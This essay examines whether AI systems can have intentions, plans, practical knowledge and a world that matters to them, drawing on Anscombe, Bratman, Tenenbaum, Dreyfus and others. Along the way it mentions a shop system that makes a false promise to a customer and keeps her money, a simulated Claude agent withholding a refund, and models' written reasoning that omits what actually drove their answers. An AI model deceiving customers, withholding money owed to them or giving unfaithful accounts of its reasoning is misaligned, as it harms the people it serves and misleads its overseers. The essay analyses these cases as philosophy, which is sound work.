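The shop system makes one choice at a time, scoring its options for one customer and taking the highest-scoring one before it goes on to the next customer. Some philosophers of action think a theory built from such choices leaves out how people organise what they do. A woman who whisks eggs in the morning may be baking a cake for a party that evening. She has a reason to whisk them because she is baking the cake, whether or not she has compared whisking with everything else she could do at that moment. Elizabeth Anscombe, Michael Bratman and Sergio Tenenbaum each describe this organisation differently, and their accounts suggest different things to look for in an AI system.

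### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", meant as a request for a reason for acting, applies to what they do. A man who jumped to see over a wall can give such a reason, but one who jumped because a door slammed can give only a cause. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question and is saying that he had no further purpose. If he did not know that he was doing something, the question does not apply, and he was not doing it intentionally.

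Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the water at its source, the leaders of a murderous government live in the house, and the man knows both facts. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he can say that he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. She thinks these are four descriptions of a single action.

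Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* explains the order of such descriptions with the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Each description depends on the one before it but not on the one after. In the same way, the man at the pump can poison the household only by filling the cistern, but he could fill the cistern without meaning to poison anyone. If he knew about the poison and pumped only because it was his job, the chain of descriptions would end with filling the cistern. He might still be guilty of the deaths, but he would not be pumping in order to cause them. He also does things that are not part of the chain, such as casting a shadow on the rocks behind him.

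Anscombe denied that this order has to come from reasoning before the action. Vashti need not have said anything to herself about eggs. The order is present in what she is doing, and her answers make it explicit. So writing out no reasoning does not by itself disqualify an AI system. But a chain of this kind is not enough, because an observer can draw one up for a thermostat. Anscombe also required that the agent know what she is doing.

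### Practical knowledge

According to Anscombe, the man at the pump knows that he is pumping without having to watch his arm. She called this practical knowledge and, following Thomas Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". Practical knowledge helps to make the action what it is, whereas ordinary knowledge has to match what is already there.

She illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could contain the same words. If the man's list says butter and he has picked up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he should go back for the butter. If the detective's list says butter when the man has picked up margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it.

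It is not obvious how knowing something could cause it. On a reading that Schwenkler develops, the knowledge makes a set of movements into one action with means and ends, much as meaning makes a set of sounds into a sentence. It is not an earlier event that sets the arm moving. Schwenkler thinks this reading is incomplete because it does not explain how the knowledge affects the movements, so he adds that people use their knowledge of what they are doing to guide themselves. For example, if the shell does not break, Vashti hits the egg again.

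Anscombe's claim about observation is harder to defend. Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make a stack of carbon copies and does not know whether the bottom copies are legible. If they are, he has made them intentionally without knowing it. Schwenkler accepts that people can act intentionally without knowing it, can be wrong about what they are doing, and sometimes need to look. In his view, their knowledge of an action is still practical if it helps bring the action about. This version is better, since someone threading a needle watches her fingers. It also means that an AI agent can check the results of its own commands and still have practical knowledge of what it is doing.

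### Plans that settle what to do

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from the fact that people have too little time to work out the best thing to do at every moment. They therefore decide some matters early and build on those decisions. Suppose a woman in Madrid decides on Monday to take Thursday's night train to Lisbon. Her decision settles the matter, gives her the new problem of how to get to the station, and rules out dinner with a friend in Madrid that evening. If she hears on Wednesday of a flight that costs five euros less, she doesn't start deliberating afresh. A mere wish to see Lisbon would do none of this, since she could wish just as strongly to have the dinner.

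Bratman uses an example about video games to distinguish intending from trying. An ambidextrous man plays two games at once, each with a target to hit. He knows the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. It still makes sense for him to aim at both, because that improves his chance of hitting one. But if aiming at a target meant intending to hit it, he would have two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which would be irrational. Bratman concludes that the man can try to hit each target without intending to hit it.

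AI researchers took up this account early. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recounts that Cohen and Levesque defined intention in 1990 as choice with commitment and gave it roles that follow Bratman's. An agent who intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out conflicting intentions, and keeps track of whether she is succeeding, but she need not intend every side effect she expects. Programmers could then build systems that stored intentions separately from beliefs and desires.

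A decision theorist can accept all this and treat plans as a way to save effort. An agent with unlimited time, she will say, could compare every option at every moment and would not need commitments. This is a reasonable reply to the train example, but it is less convincing when more thinking would not remove a person's difficulty. Tenenbaum believes such cases are everywhere.

### Ends that are vague and take time

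In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Tenenbaum proposes the extended theory of rationality. It starts with the intentional pursuit of an end, whereas most modern theories start with a momentary state of mind, such as a preference, and ask which choice it supports. In such a pursuit, someone does one thing for the sake of another, as when she makes batter because she is making a cake. She may pursue the cake for an hour, with gaps in which she checks on the cat. The theory requires her to pursue sufficient means to her ends and to give up an end when she realises that she cannot achieve them all. It does not specify which ends she should have, so it is a theory of instrumental rationality, like Hume's.

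Ends are usually vague. In *Rational Powers in Action I*, a blog post about his book, Tenenbaum gives the example of someone who is writing a book but has not settled how good or how long it must be, or when it must be finished. Tenenbaum claims that all the ends people have are vague in this way, which seems too strong, since someone can want to catch the 8.15 train. But the ends that shape a life, such as being a good parent or doing one's job properly, do seem to be vague like this.

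A second post, *Rational Powers in Action II*, argues that decision theory demands too much precision of such ends. Tenenbaum asks whether it would be better to read 3,182 novels in a lifetime while barely doing one's job, or 3,181 while doing the job slightly better. Most people have no answer, and it is hard to see why rationality should require one. He also describes a subway journey to work that he spends staring into space. At each moment he could have marked a student's paper, read, or moved to a slightly better seat. A theory that requires him to maximise at every moment implies that he probably fell short many times, although he travelled to work sensibly. Defenders of the theory can reply that it describes an ideal nobody is expected to reach. The subway example would then show only how remote the ideal is. This reply works less well for the novels example, because even unlimited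 time to think might not settle which option is better.

Tenenbaum's most unusual claim is that a person's rationality over a period does not depend only on her rationality at each moment in it. Suppose a novelist has every afternoon free for ten years. One afternoon at the cinema makes no difference to whether she finishes her novel, so she does nothing wrong by going. But if she goes every afternoon, she will write nothing, and she will have pursued her end badly over the ten years even though no single afternoon was a mistake.

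### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990) presents a harder version of this problem. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week turning it up seems worth it for the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return all of it to be back at 0.

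A standard optimiser with a fixed utility for each final state avoids this outcome. Let n be the setting at which the man stops, and count utility in units of 10,000 dollars. If the pain costs him n²/400 units, then

U(n) = n − n²/400

| Final setting | Money | Cost of the pain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
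| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | −1,500 |

The optimiser stops at 200 with 2 million dollars, because going on to 201 would lower its utility by 1/400 of a unit, which is worth 25 dollars. It therefore refuses another 10,000 dollars to avoid an increase in pain that nobody can feel.

The man's preferences do not fit this function or any other. If U rose at each of the thousand steps, U(1,000) would be higher than U(0), but he is certain that it is lower. A decision theorist concludes that he is wrong about at least one step, and there is some evidence for this. Settings 200 and 201 may feel the same when he compares them directly, yet he might be able to tell 201 from 190 but not 200 from 190, which would suggest a real difference between 200 and 201 that the direct comparison missed.

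Foresight protected the trader with three pitches, but it does not help much here. Suppose the man would always rather stop than go up by 100 settings or more, but is always willing to go up by fewer. He can predict that from any setting above 900 he would continue to 1,000, so he would stop at 900 if he got there. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 800 rather than end up at 900, and so on down the dial. At 0 he sees that accepting the first payment would lead him to 100, so he refuses it and gets nothing. If the dial had 1,050 settings, he would stop at 50 and take 500,000 dollars. How far he goes would therefore depend on how many settings the dial has, even though he never intends to reach the last one.

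Tenenbaum's theory instead holds that the man's two ends, money and a life without much pain, are not precise enough to make one setting the best. He may go on at any given setting, but not at all of them. He must stop somewhere acceptable, and if he reaches 1,000 he has failed over the whole period, even if no single step was a mistake. The optimiser reaches a sensible result only because someone has given it a more exact view about pain and money than the man has. In Tenenbaum's terms, to make such a view a requirement of instrumental rationality would be to tell people what to care about.

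This describes the man's trouble more faithfully, but it helps him less than the optimiser's answer does. He still has to stop at some particular setting. Quinn thought that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, and Bratman's account explains how an intention could keep him to it. But if he plans to stop at 200, goes on to 201 and then stops, Tenenbaum's theory seems to imply that he has made no mistake, since 201 is acceptable too. That seems right for one extra step, but at 201 he can use the same reasoning to go on, and the theory gives him little protection against doing so.

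Many AI systems optimise over more than the present moment, contrary to the charge against optimisers. Reinforcement learning scores a policy on the whole course of events that follows from it, so a trained system could learn to stop near setting 200. Tenenbaum's objection still applies to how the scores are obtained. Developers often train language models by fitting a reward function to people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The self-torturer would favour the higher setting every time if an engineer asked him to compare neighbouring ones. No reward function could fit all those answers and also his judgement that 1,000 is worse than 0, so the engineer would have to overrule at least one of his judgements.

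### Brunero's objections to the extended theory

Two objections to Tenenbaum's theory concern its basic rules rather than its treatment of the self-torturer. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, first argues that the theory applies too late. Suppose someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that they must register online tonight, but does not intend to register. They are already irrational, though they have not yet done anything towards swimming. A theory that begins with the pursuit of an end seems unable to account for this.

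Tenenbaum can answer that a pursuit may start with a gap, so that deciding to swim in the race is already the beginning of swimming in it. Brunero replies that some action must follow the gap. If the swimmer never registers, packs or travels, the gap isn't part of any action. Brunero suggests that the theory should include intentions for the future, as well as actions, among its starting points. This small change brings Tenenbaum's view closer to Bratman's.

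The second objection is more damaging. On Tenenbaum's theory, someone with an end must take means sufficient to achieve it, and she is irrational if she knowingly does not. Brunero imagines Patty, the head of a philosophy department, who wants permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it. Instead, she lobbies a committee and writes a detailed request, without knowing whether that will be enough. Patty is not irrational, even though she does not take the only means she knows to be sufficient.

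Tenenbaum's book suggests that someone in Patty's position should change her end from getting a hire to trying to get one, and lobbying is certainly enough to count as trying. Brunero finds this artificial, because Patty wants a logician, not an attempt to get one. The change also makes the theory too permissive in other cases. If getting a hire would automatically put Patty on the hiring committee, she cannot sensibly aim both to get one and to stay off the committee, but she could aim both to *try* to get one and to stay off it, since the attempt may fail.

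Brunero then changes the story so that the mathematics department is willing to give Patty a post, and she need only walk over and collect the paperwork. She has an irrational terror of the mathematics building, so she refuses to go and lobbies the committee as before. She is as unwilling to take the sure means as she was in the first story, so if unwillingness excused her then, it should excuse her now too. Brunero thinks the cases differ because she has a good reason to avoid blackmail but no good reason to avoid the building. If he is right, a theory of instrumental rationality cannot always judge how well someone pursues her ends without judging some of her reasons. An instrumentalist could reply that Patty cares about behaving decently and does not, on reflection, care about avoiding a building. That reply distinguishes the two cases, but it would excuse her again if she came to accept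 her terror as part of who she was.

### A definition of intention for machines

Systems that learn from data do not come with intentions that a programmer has stored and labelled. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that could apply to them. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which is close to what Anscombe's question asks about. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. With simplified notation, an agent that does *a* intends outcome *o* if there is an alternative *b* for which

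E(U | a) ≤ E(U | b, with o fixed as a would have made it)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he did not intend to destroy the car, though he knew the fire would destroy it. The full definition adds conditions for people who act for several reasons at once and for outcomes that depend partly on chance.

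The same test works on the shop system's figures. Refusing the customer is worth −6.0 dollars and the false promise −0.5. Suppose that refusing would bring her back as often as the false promise does, with probability 0.5. Refusing would then be worth −0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 15, or 0, and the system would not make the promise. It therefore intends her to come back. By the same test, her being 20 dollars poorer is a side effect. If she were going to lose 20 dollars on the way home in any case, paying her would be worth no more to the shop. Yet the shop does intend to keep the 20 dollars, and it seems too convenient to say that it intends to keep her money but not that she should go without it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the definition has this problem too.

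Researchers usually cannot see what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. They fix an outcome in advance and observe whether the system acts differently. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right and the coin is normally at the far end. One trained agent kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been running in order to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version agrees with the original for a system that always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

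Language models are a long way from meeting that condition. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't be used to choose between these explanations, because the new wording did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

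The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if someone else has warmed the room, so it would seem to intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents. Anscombe would object that the thermostat cannot answer her question. Bratman would object that the definition does not require commitment, since it deals with one decision at a time and leaves out intentions for the future. The test is a good way to identify what a choice was for, but a system can pass it without having any plans.

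### Williams on intention-like representations

In "Intention-like representations in language models?", Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examines whether anything inside a language model has five features of human intentions, some of them taken from Bratman. In an interview about the paper, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he explains that intentions direct behaviour instead of describing the world, and that people can form them long before they act. Intentions can also be abstract, like the intention to find a well-paid job, and they involve commitment and guide further planning.

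Williams considers two kinds of internal state. Researchers found the first by giving models pairs of opposites, such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", and extracting a state that seemed to stand for the task of finding an opposite. When they inserted this state into a model that was reading only the word "common", the model answered "rare". Anthropic found the second kind while studying how its model Claude writes rhymes. Before Claude began the second line of a couplet, a state standing for "rabbit" was active, and it influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it.

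These states have some of the five features. They affect what the model does, they can be fairly abstract, and the rhyming case involves something like working towards an end. Williams finds the weakest resemblance in commitment, because he thinks such states bias the outcome without settling it. While "rabbit" was active, states for other possible rhymes such as "habit" were active too, and each had some influence on the line. The model also draws its final word partly at random, so it might end the line differently on another occasion.

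Bratman's man with the two video games aims at two targets and is ready to hit either, so he tries to hit each without intending to. The model seems to be in a similar position with its two rhymes. The main question is whether anything in the system, once it has settled on an option, rules out the alternatives and resists reconsideration. The random draw is a lesser obstacle, because a person can toss a coin between two restaurants and then be fully committed to the one that wins.

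Written notes kept outside the network might do this. Agents built on language models often keep such notes, and a shop agent might write "pay this customer on Friday" and read the note again before each later step. We could then look for Bratman's features directly. If the note works as an intention, the agent should turn down a purchase on Thursday that would leave too little money for the payment. It should reconsider the payment if the customer turns out to have been paid already, but not because someone offers it a slightly better use of the money. The note would be a reminder rather than an intention if the agent weighed it afresh each time, as one more piece of text.

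"Artificial Artists and their Intentions" (listed on PhilPeople), which Williams wrote with colleagues, is more favourable than his other paper. It argues that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in some generative models. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning. These claims conflict less than they seem to because they concern different intentions, and a model might, for example, aim at a rhyme without being able to mean anything by the word it chooses.

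Williams follows a more general method of listing the features of a belief, desire or intention and searching for an internal state that has them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls this method familiar and powerful. It gives a clear verdict when a state has every feature on a list, but Williams has to decide what to say about states that have only some of the features of an intention. Researchers could look at what a model does instead, but *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns that models learn to imitate people, so text that looks like the pursuit of a goal is weak evidence of a goal. It mentions a finding from psychology that could help. People recognise material about intentions they have yet to carry out more readily than material about intentions they have completed. An internal state that was strong while a task was unfinished and faded when it was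 done would be behaving like an intention, whatever the model wrote about it.

### Whether a model's explanation is practical knowledge

Suppose a shop agent refunds a customer and, when asked why, says that it owed her the money. The answer could express practical knowledge, like the shopper's list, or be a later report, like the detective's. We can't tell which from the words. A language model can usually read a record of what it has done, and it is good at producing plausible reasons for the actions recorded there. A second model that had nothing to do with the refund could read the same record and give the same explanation.

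If a model explains its own actions no better than another model that has only the record, it is probably explaining them as an observer would. Timing also provides some evidence. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that every dollar matters before it withheld a customer's refund, so the thought came early enough to guide the action. But experiments have found that models' written reasoning sometimes leaves out what actually produced their answers, so a reason stated before an action may not have influenced it. Researchers can test this by deleting the stated reason or replacing it with a different one and seeing whether the model acts differently.

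Asking a model about itself is less useful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that one cannot tell from conversation whether a model is introspecting or making things up. The researchers therefore inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked what it reported. In some situations, models detected an inserted concept and named it correctly. This is evidence that their reports are sometimes sensitive to their internal states, but not yet that they have practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, because a model that accurately detects its own states could still be only observing them.

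A better test, based on the shopping list, is to create a mismatch between what the agent says it is doing and what it does. Suppose it says "I am refunding this customer", but the payment goes to the wrong account. An observer would correct the statement to say that the agent had paid a stranger, while an agent with practical knowledge would correct the payment. Some systems would probably do so, since coding agents already rewrite programs that fail a test. But the correction would be convincing evidence of practical knowledge only if it depended on what the agent said it was doing. If researchers changed the statement to "I am testing the payment system", the agent should leave the error alone or just record it.

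People would also fail some versions of these tests. They often explain poorly what they did last week, and sometimes invent explanations, but a bad memory does not show that they acted without knowing what they were doing. For the same reason, a model's false account of an earlier action is weak evidence that it acted without such knowledge, and researchers would learn more by questioning it while it is still acting. The hypothetical shop system cannot be questioned. Its owner can look at the figures and say that it made the promise to bring the customer back, and wanted her back for the profit. The owner's account of what the promise was for is correct, but the system does not use it to guide anything.

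## The view that competence requires a world in which something matters to the agent

Before the shop system could calculate anything, someone had to specify its three options, the mishaps that might follow, and what the customer's return was worth. No such list exists in a real shop. The customer may write that she is in hospital and needs the money today, or the request may come from her widower. Some philosophers think that noticing what matters in a situation is the harder part of acting well, and that only an agent to which something matters can do it. If they are right, better optimisation alone will not produce world-competence.

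### Small worlds and large ones

The contrast between small and large worlds comes from Savage (1972), one of the founders of modern decision theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, he uses "the world" for whatever a person is uncertain about and "state" for a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant, so an act has one consequence in each state. In his example, a man offers to finish making an omelet after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl.

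Savage describes the consequences in words. To give them numerical values, suppose each egg in the omelet is worth 1 point, washing a saucer subtracts half a point, and the egg is rotten with probability p.

| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet: 6 | No omelet: 0 | 6 − 6p |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 5.5 | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 4.5 | 5.5 − p |
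| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet: 5 | Five-egg omelet: 5 | 5 |

The man should use the bowl if p is below 10 per cent, the saucer if it is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the bin if it is higher.

Savage expected the objection that such a table is incomplete, and he answered that one can always extend it. If the man does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, the table needs four states instead of two. But every further yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so thirty questions produce more than a billion. Extending the table to its limit would require him to choose a single plan for the rest of his life, covering everything that might happen. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot plan even a picnic this way. They have to limit themselves to a small world and decide within it. He admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing small worlds,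 and suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience.

He summed up the two approaches in the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses these proverbs to define small and large worlds. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

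A world can be too large because it has too many possibilities to search, as chess does, or because no set of rules fixes what can happen, as in a kitchen. While the man considers the egg, he may smell gas, remember that a guest is allergic to eggs, or see a child climbing onto a stool by the stove. The table includes none of these, and calculating 6 − 6p more accurately will not add them. More computing power clearly helps with chess, but whether it also helps in the kitchen depends on how a system comes to notice such things.

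### The frame problem

AI researchers met a narrow version of this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving it changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program cannot deduce that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers can add a rule for each such case, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N rules, or nearly 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 properties. Logicians have largely solved this problem by letting programs assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed.

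Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a thinker can attend to what is relevant without first checking everything. Suppose a robot that stores its knowledge as sentences takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. It must update the sentence about where the cup is, but not the ones about the date, the temperature or the teapot. It could save time by updating only the facts that bear directly on its goal. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot will later look for it in the wrong place.

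In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett tells a story about robots that fail because they consider too little or too much. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and pulls out the wagon the battery is on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting another irrelevant proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant facts, but it sits outside the door listing thousands of facts to ignore until the bomb explodes.

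Which facts are relevant to the robot in the kitchen depends on its task. When it is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, and when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Telling the robot which facts are relevant to each task is not enough, because it also has to recognise which task or situation it is in, and it can do that only by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here, since each context would need a wider one to identify it.

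One reply is that people overlook things as well, so a robot needs only some workable limit on what it considers. Jerry Fodor answered that this leaves open how to draw the limit. That is fair, but people face the same difficulty and do manage to draw one. Dennett describes making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight. He does not consciously consider that mayonnaise will not dissolve the knife, yet he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned, so something in him was sensitive to many facts he never thought about. He concludes that the frame problem is everyone's problem, not only AI's. If physical creatures have solved it, the problem does not prove that machines cannot, though it does show that an agent must do more than score a given list of options.

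### Dreyfus on skilled coping

Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they do not start from a list of facts. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work, he drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that everyday competence is mostly a bodily skill, which he called skilled coping. Suppose a child runs into the kitchen while a woman is carrying a hot pan, and she lifts the pan and turns away from him. Years of practice have taught her to see the child as someone to keep clear of the pan, so she acts without searching her beliefs about children and heat.

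According to Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008), Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes his view that the meaningful objects people live among are "the world itself", not a model stored in the brain. The woman can respond to the kitchen itself, so she does not have to keep a description of it up to date.

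This explains why she never considers the colour of the walls, but it explains less about how her skill works. Removing stored descriptions is not enough. Rodney Brooks built robots that did without them and reacted directly to their surroundings, but Dreyfus complained that they responded only to fixed features and not to changing significance. Dreyfus (2007) argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that such projects needed to become more Heideggerian. He preferred Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which past experience leaves stable patterns of activity that sort situations by the responses they call for.

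But an artificial neural network also has patterns left by experience. *Components* contrasts giving a machine rules for recognising strawberries, such as "red" and "dimpled", with showing it many strawberries until it can recognise them itself. Language models learned from examples, so Dreyfus's objection to explicit rules and facts does not apply to them. This leaves his claim that the skill has to be bodily, which is plausible for carrying a hot pan but less so for noticing that a letter about a refund comes from someone who has just been widowed.

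### Haugeland on giving a damn

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples is a person who says that he left his raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. Readers know that "it" means the raincoat because they know why people put wet things in bathtubs. Haugeland thought that understanding many stories takes more than such knowledge. To understand why a character is ashamed, for example, a reader needs some sense of what it is to have a life that can go well or badly.

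In later essays, collected in *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland connected caring with getting things right. Suppose a cook weighs a teaspoon of salt and the scales show four kilograms. If she cares about the result, she cannot just write the figure down. She has to check whether something is leaning on the scales and try again. If the reading stays the same after every check, she has to give up a belief about salt or scales. Haugeland held that people's claims are about objects only because people commit themselves to standards for those objects and refuse to tolerate violations.

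A programmer can easily make a machine reject any reading above 100 grams. Haugeland's followers can reply that the refusal is then the programmer's, and that it covers only an error the programmer foresaw. The second objection is stronger, because a committed cook also looks for errors nobody warned her about. But this is a difference in behavior, and a machine might learn to behave the same way. Haugeland's argument makes it plausible that competence requires an open-ended refusal to accept what does not make sense, but it does not establish that the refusal must come from a life that can go badly.

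### Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do reckoning, meaning calculation with representations, and held that they can far surpass people at it. He distinguished this from judgment, which is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the actual situation. Someone who judges holds her representations answerable to the world they are about.

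If a shop's stock file lists three cartons of milk but the shelf is empty, a program that only reckons will go on selling milk, because the file is all it has. A shop assistant who sees the shelf will correct the file, because she takes the file to be about the shelf. A file's categories can also be wrong. If the shop sorts its post into "refund requests" and "complaints", a letter from a widower may fit neither, and the assistant should notice that neither category serves him. Smith thought that the world does not come already divided into objects and kinds, so a competent agent must be ready to divide it differently.

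An engineer could install a camera above the shelf, but its image is another representation, so on a strict reading the program still never reaches the milk. The assistant doesn't compare the file with the bare world either, because she relies on her eyes, which can mislead her. The difference between her and the program must be that she treats the file and what she sees as two sources about one shelf, investigates when they conflict, and does not favor the file because it is convenient. A coding agent already does a little of this when it runs a program to check whether its description of the program is true. Smith would want it to care about the difference between the description and the program, which brings back the question of what caring requires.

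### The enactivist argument

Enactivists give an answer in terms of life. They think that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, apply this idea to language models. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent does something by itself according to goals or norms.
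2. These norms must be its own, and not only a designer's or a user's.
3. A system that constantly produces or sustains itself, and would otherwise fall apart, has norms of its own, because some things help it to continue and others harm it.
4. A system that does not sustain itself in some such way has no norms of its own.
5. Language models do not sustain themselves in any such way.
6. Language models are therefore not agents.

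The model case for this view is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Because the bacterium has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. It also changes its relation to its surroundings by swimming to where there is more sugar. The bacterium therefore meets the three conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros set for agency: the system makes itself a distinct individual, its norms come from doing so, and it is the source of what it does.

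They argue that ChatGPT fails the test of individuality because people build and maintain it. It is also unclear whether the system is the text passing through it, the fixed set of operations, or the hardware, for which it makes no difference whether it processes any text. Its norms come from a training objective outside it, and nothing is at stake for it when it fails. It also isn't the source of what it does, because it starts only when prompted and then runs to the end of its answer. They accept that memory, planning and tools partly reduce this dependence on prompts, because a model can then write instructions that steer its own later steps.

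Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. But he is surely still an agent, so an agent can keep its memory outside itself. They then have to say that he, unlike the model, has a life to sustain, which makes their argument depend on the fourth premise.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence about norms is also weaker than it looks. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, although it can often find the mistake when asked. But agents that test their own programs and repair them after a failure do not need a person to point out each error. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that someone else set the test, but people learn most of their standards from others too.

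### From staying alive to having reasons

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, connect self-maintenance with the frame problem. They argue that an organism has to turn an ill-defined situation into a definite problem before it can solve anything. Features of the situation are relevant when they help or hinder its goals, so a system with no goals of its own has no basis for telling which features are relevant. They argue that an organism has goals of its own because it has to keep itself alive, and conclude that only organisms act "for their own reasons".

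That conclusion requires three claims beyond the fact that sugar helps a bacterium to continue: that sugar is good for the bacterium, that the bacterium has a reason to swim towards it, and that it swims for that reason. Self-maintenance makes the first claim plausible. But gardeners say that water is good for tomatoes without thinking that a tomato plant has a reason to drink. And the bacterium does not act for a reason just because its swimming fits its needs, any more than the jammed drinks machine did when it returned the customer's coins.

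Jaeger and colleagues call survival only a lower bound for norms, so they can start with the bacterium and appeal to evolution for the rest. They would then need to explain how creatures went from having needs to weighing considerations. That explanation might depend on language, memory and planning, which artificial systems could have without metabolism.

Human beings also have norms that conflict with survival. If staying alive were the only source of norms, a hunger striker would be failing by her only standard. Barandiaran and Almendros avoid this result by allowing norms to arise at levels above metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through her actions. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, and by doing so remains the kind of person who cares about such sentences.

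This makes the view much more believable, but it also weakens the case against machines. If a self-sustaining network of habits can produce norms, metabolism is not essential. Barandiaran and Almendros can still say that today's models have no such network, because a conversation does not change a model whose training is over. But that depends on how engineers now build and run the models. An agent whose notes and conduct shaped each other for years would come closer to having such a network, and Chai and Railton's graded account of situated agency allows for intermediate cases.

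### What language models do to the frame problem

The philosophical frame problem arose for machines that store their knowledge as sentences and draw inferences from them. Language models do not work this way, and they can judge what is relevant in many everyday situations that defeated earlier programs. Programmers did not have to give them a rule about bathtubs or tell them to ignore the colour of the walls. The Winograd schema challenge consists of sentences like the one about the raincoat, in which readers need common sense to see what a pronoun refers to. Barandiaran and Almendros report that researchers now consider it obsolete, and that models have also passed Winogrande and HellaSwag, harder tests of common sense designed to be difficult for them.

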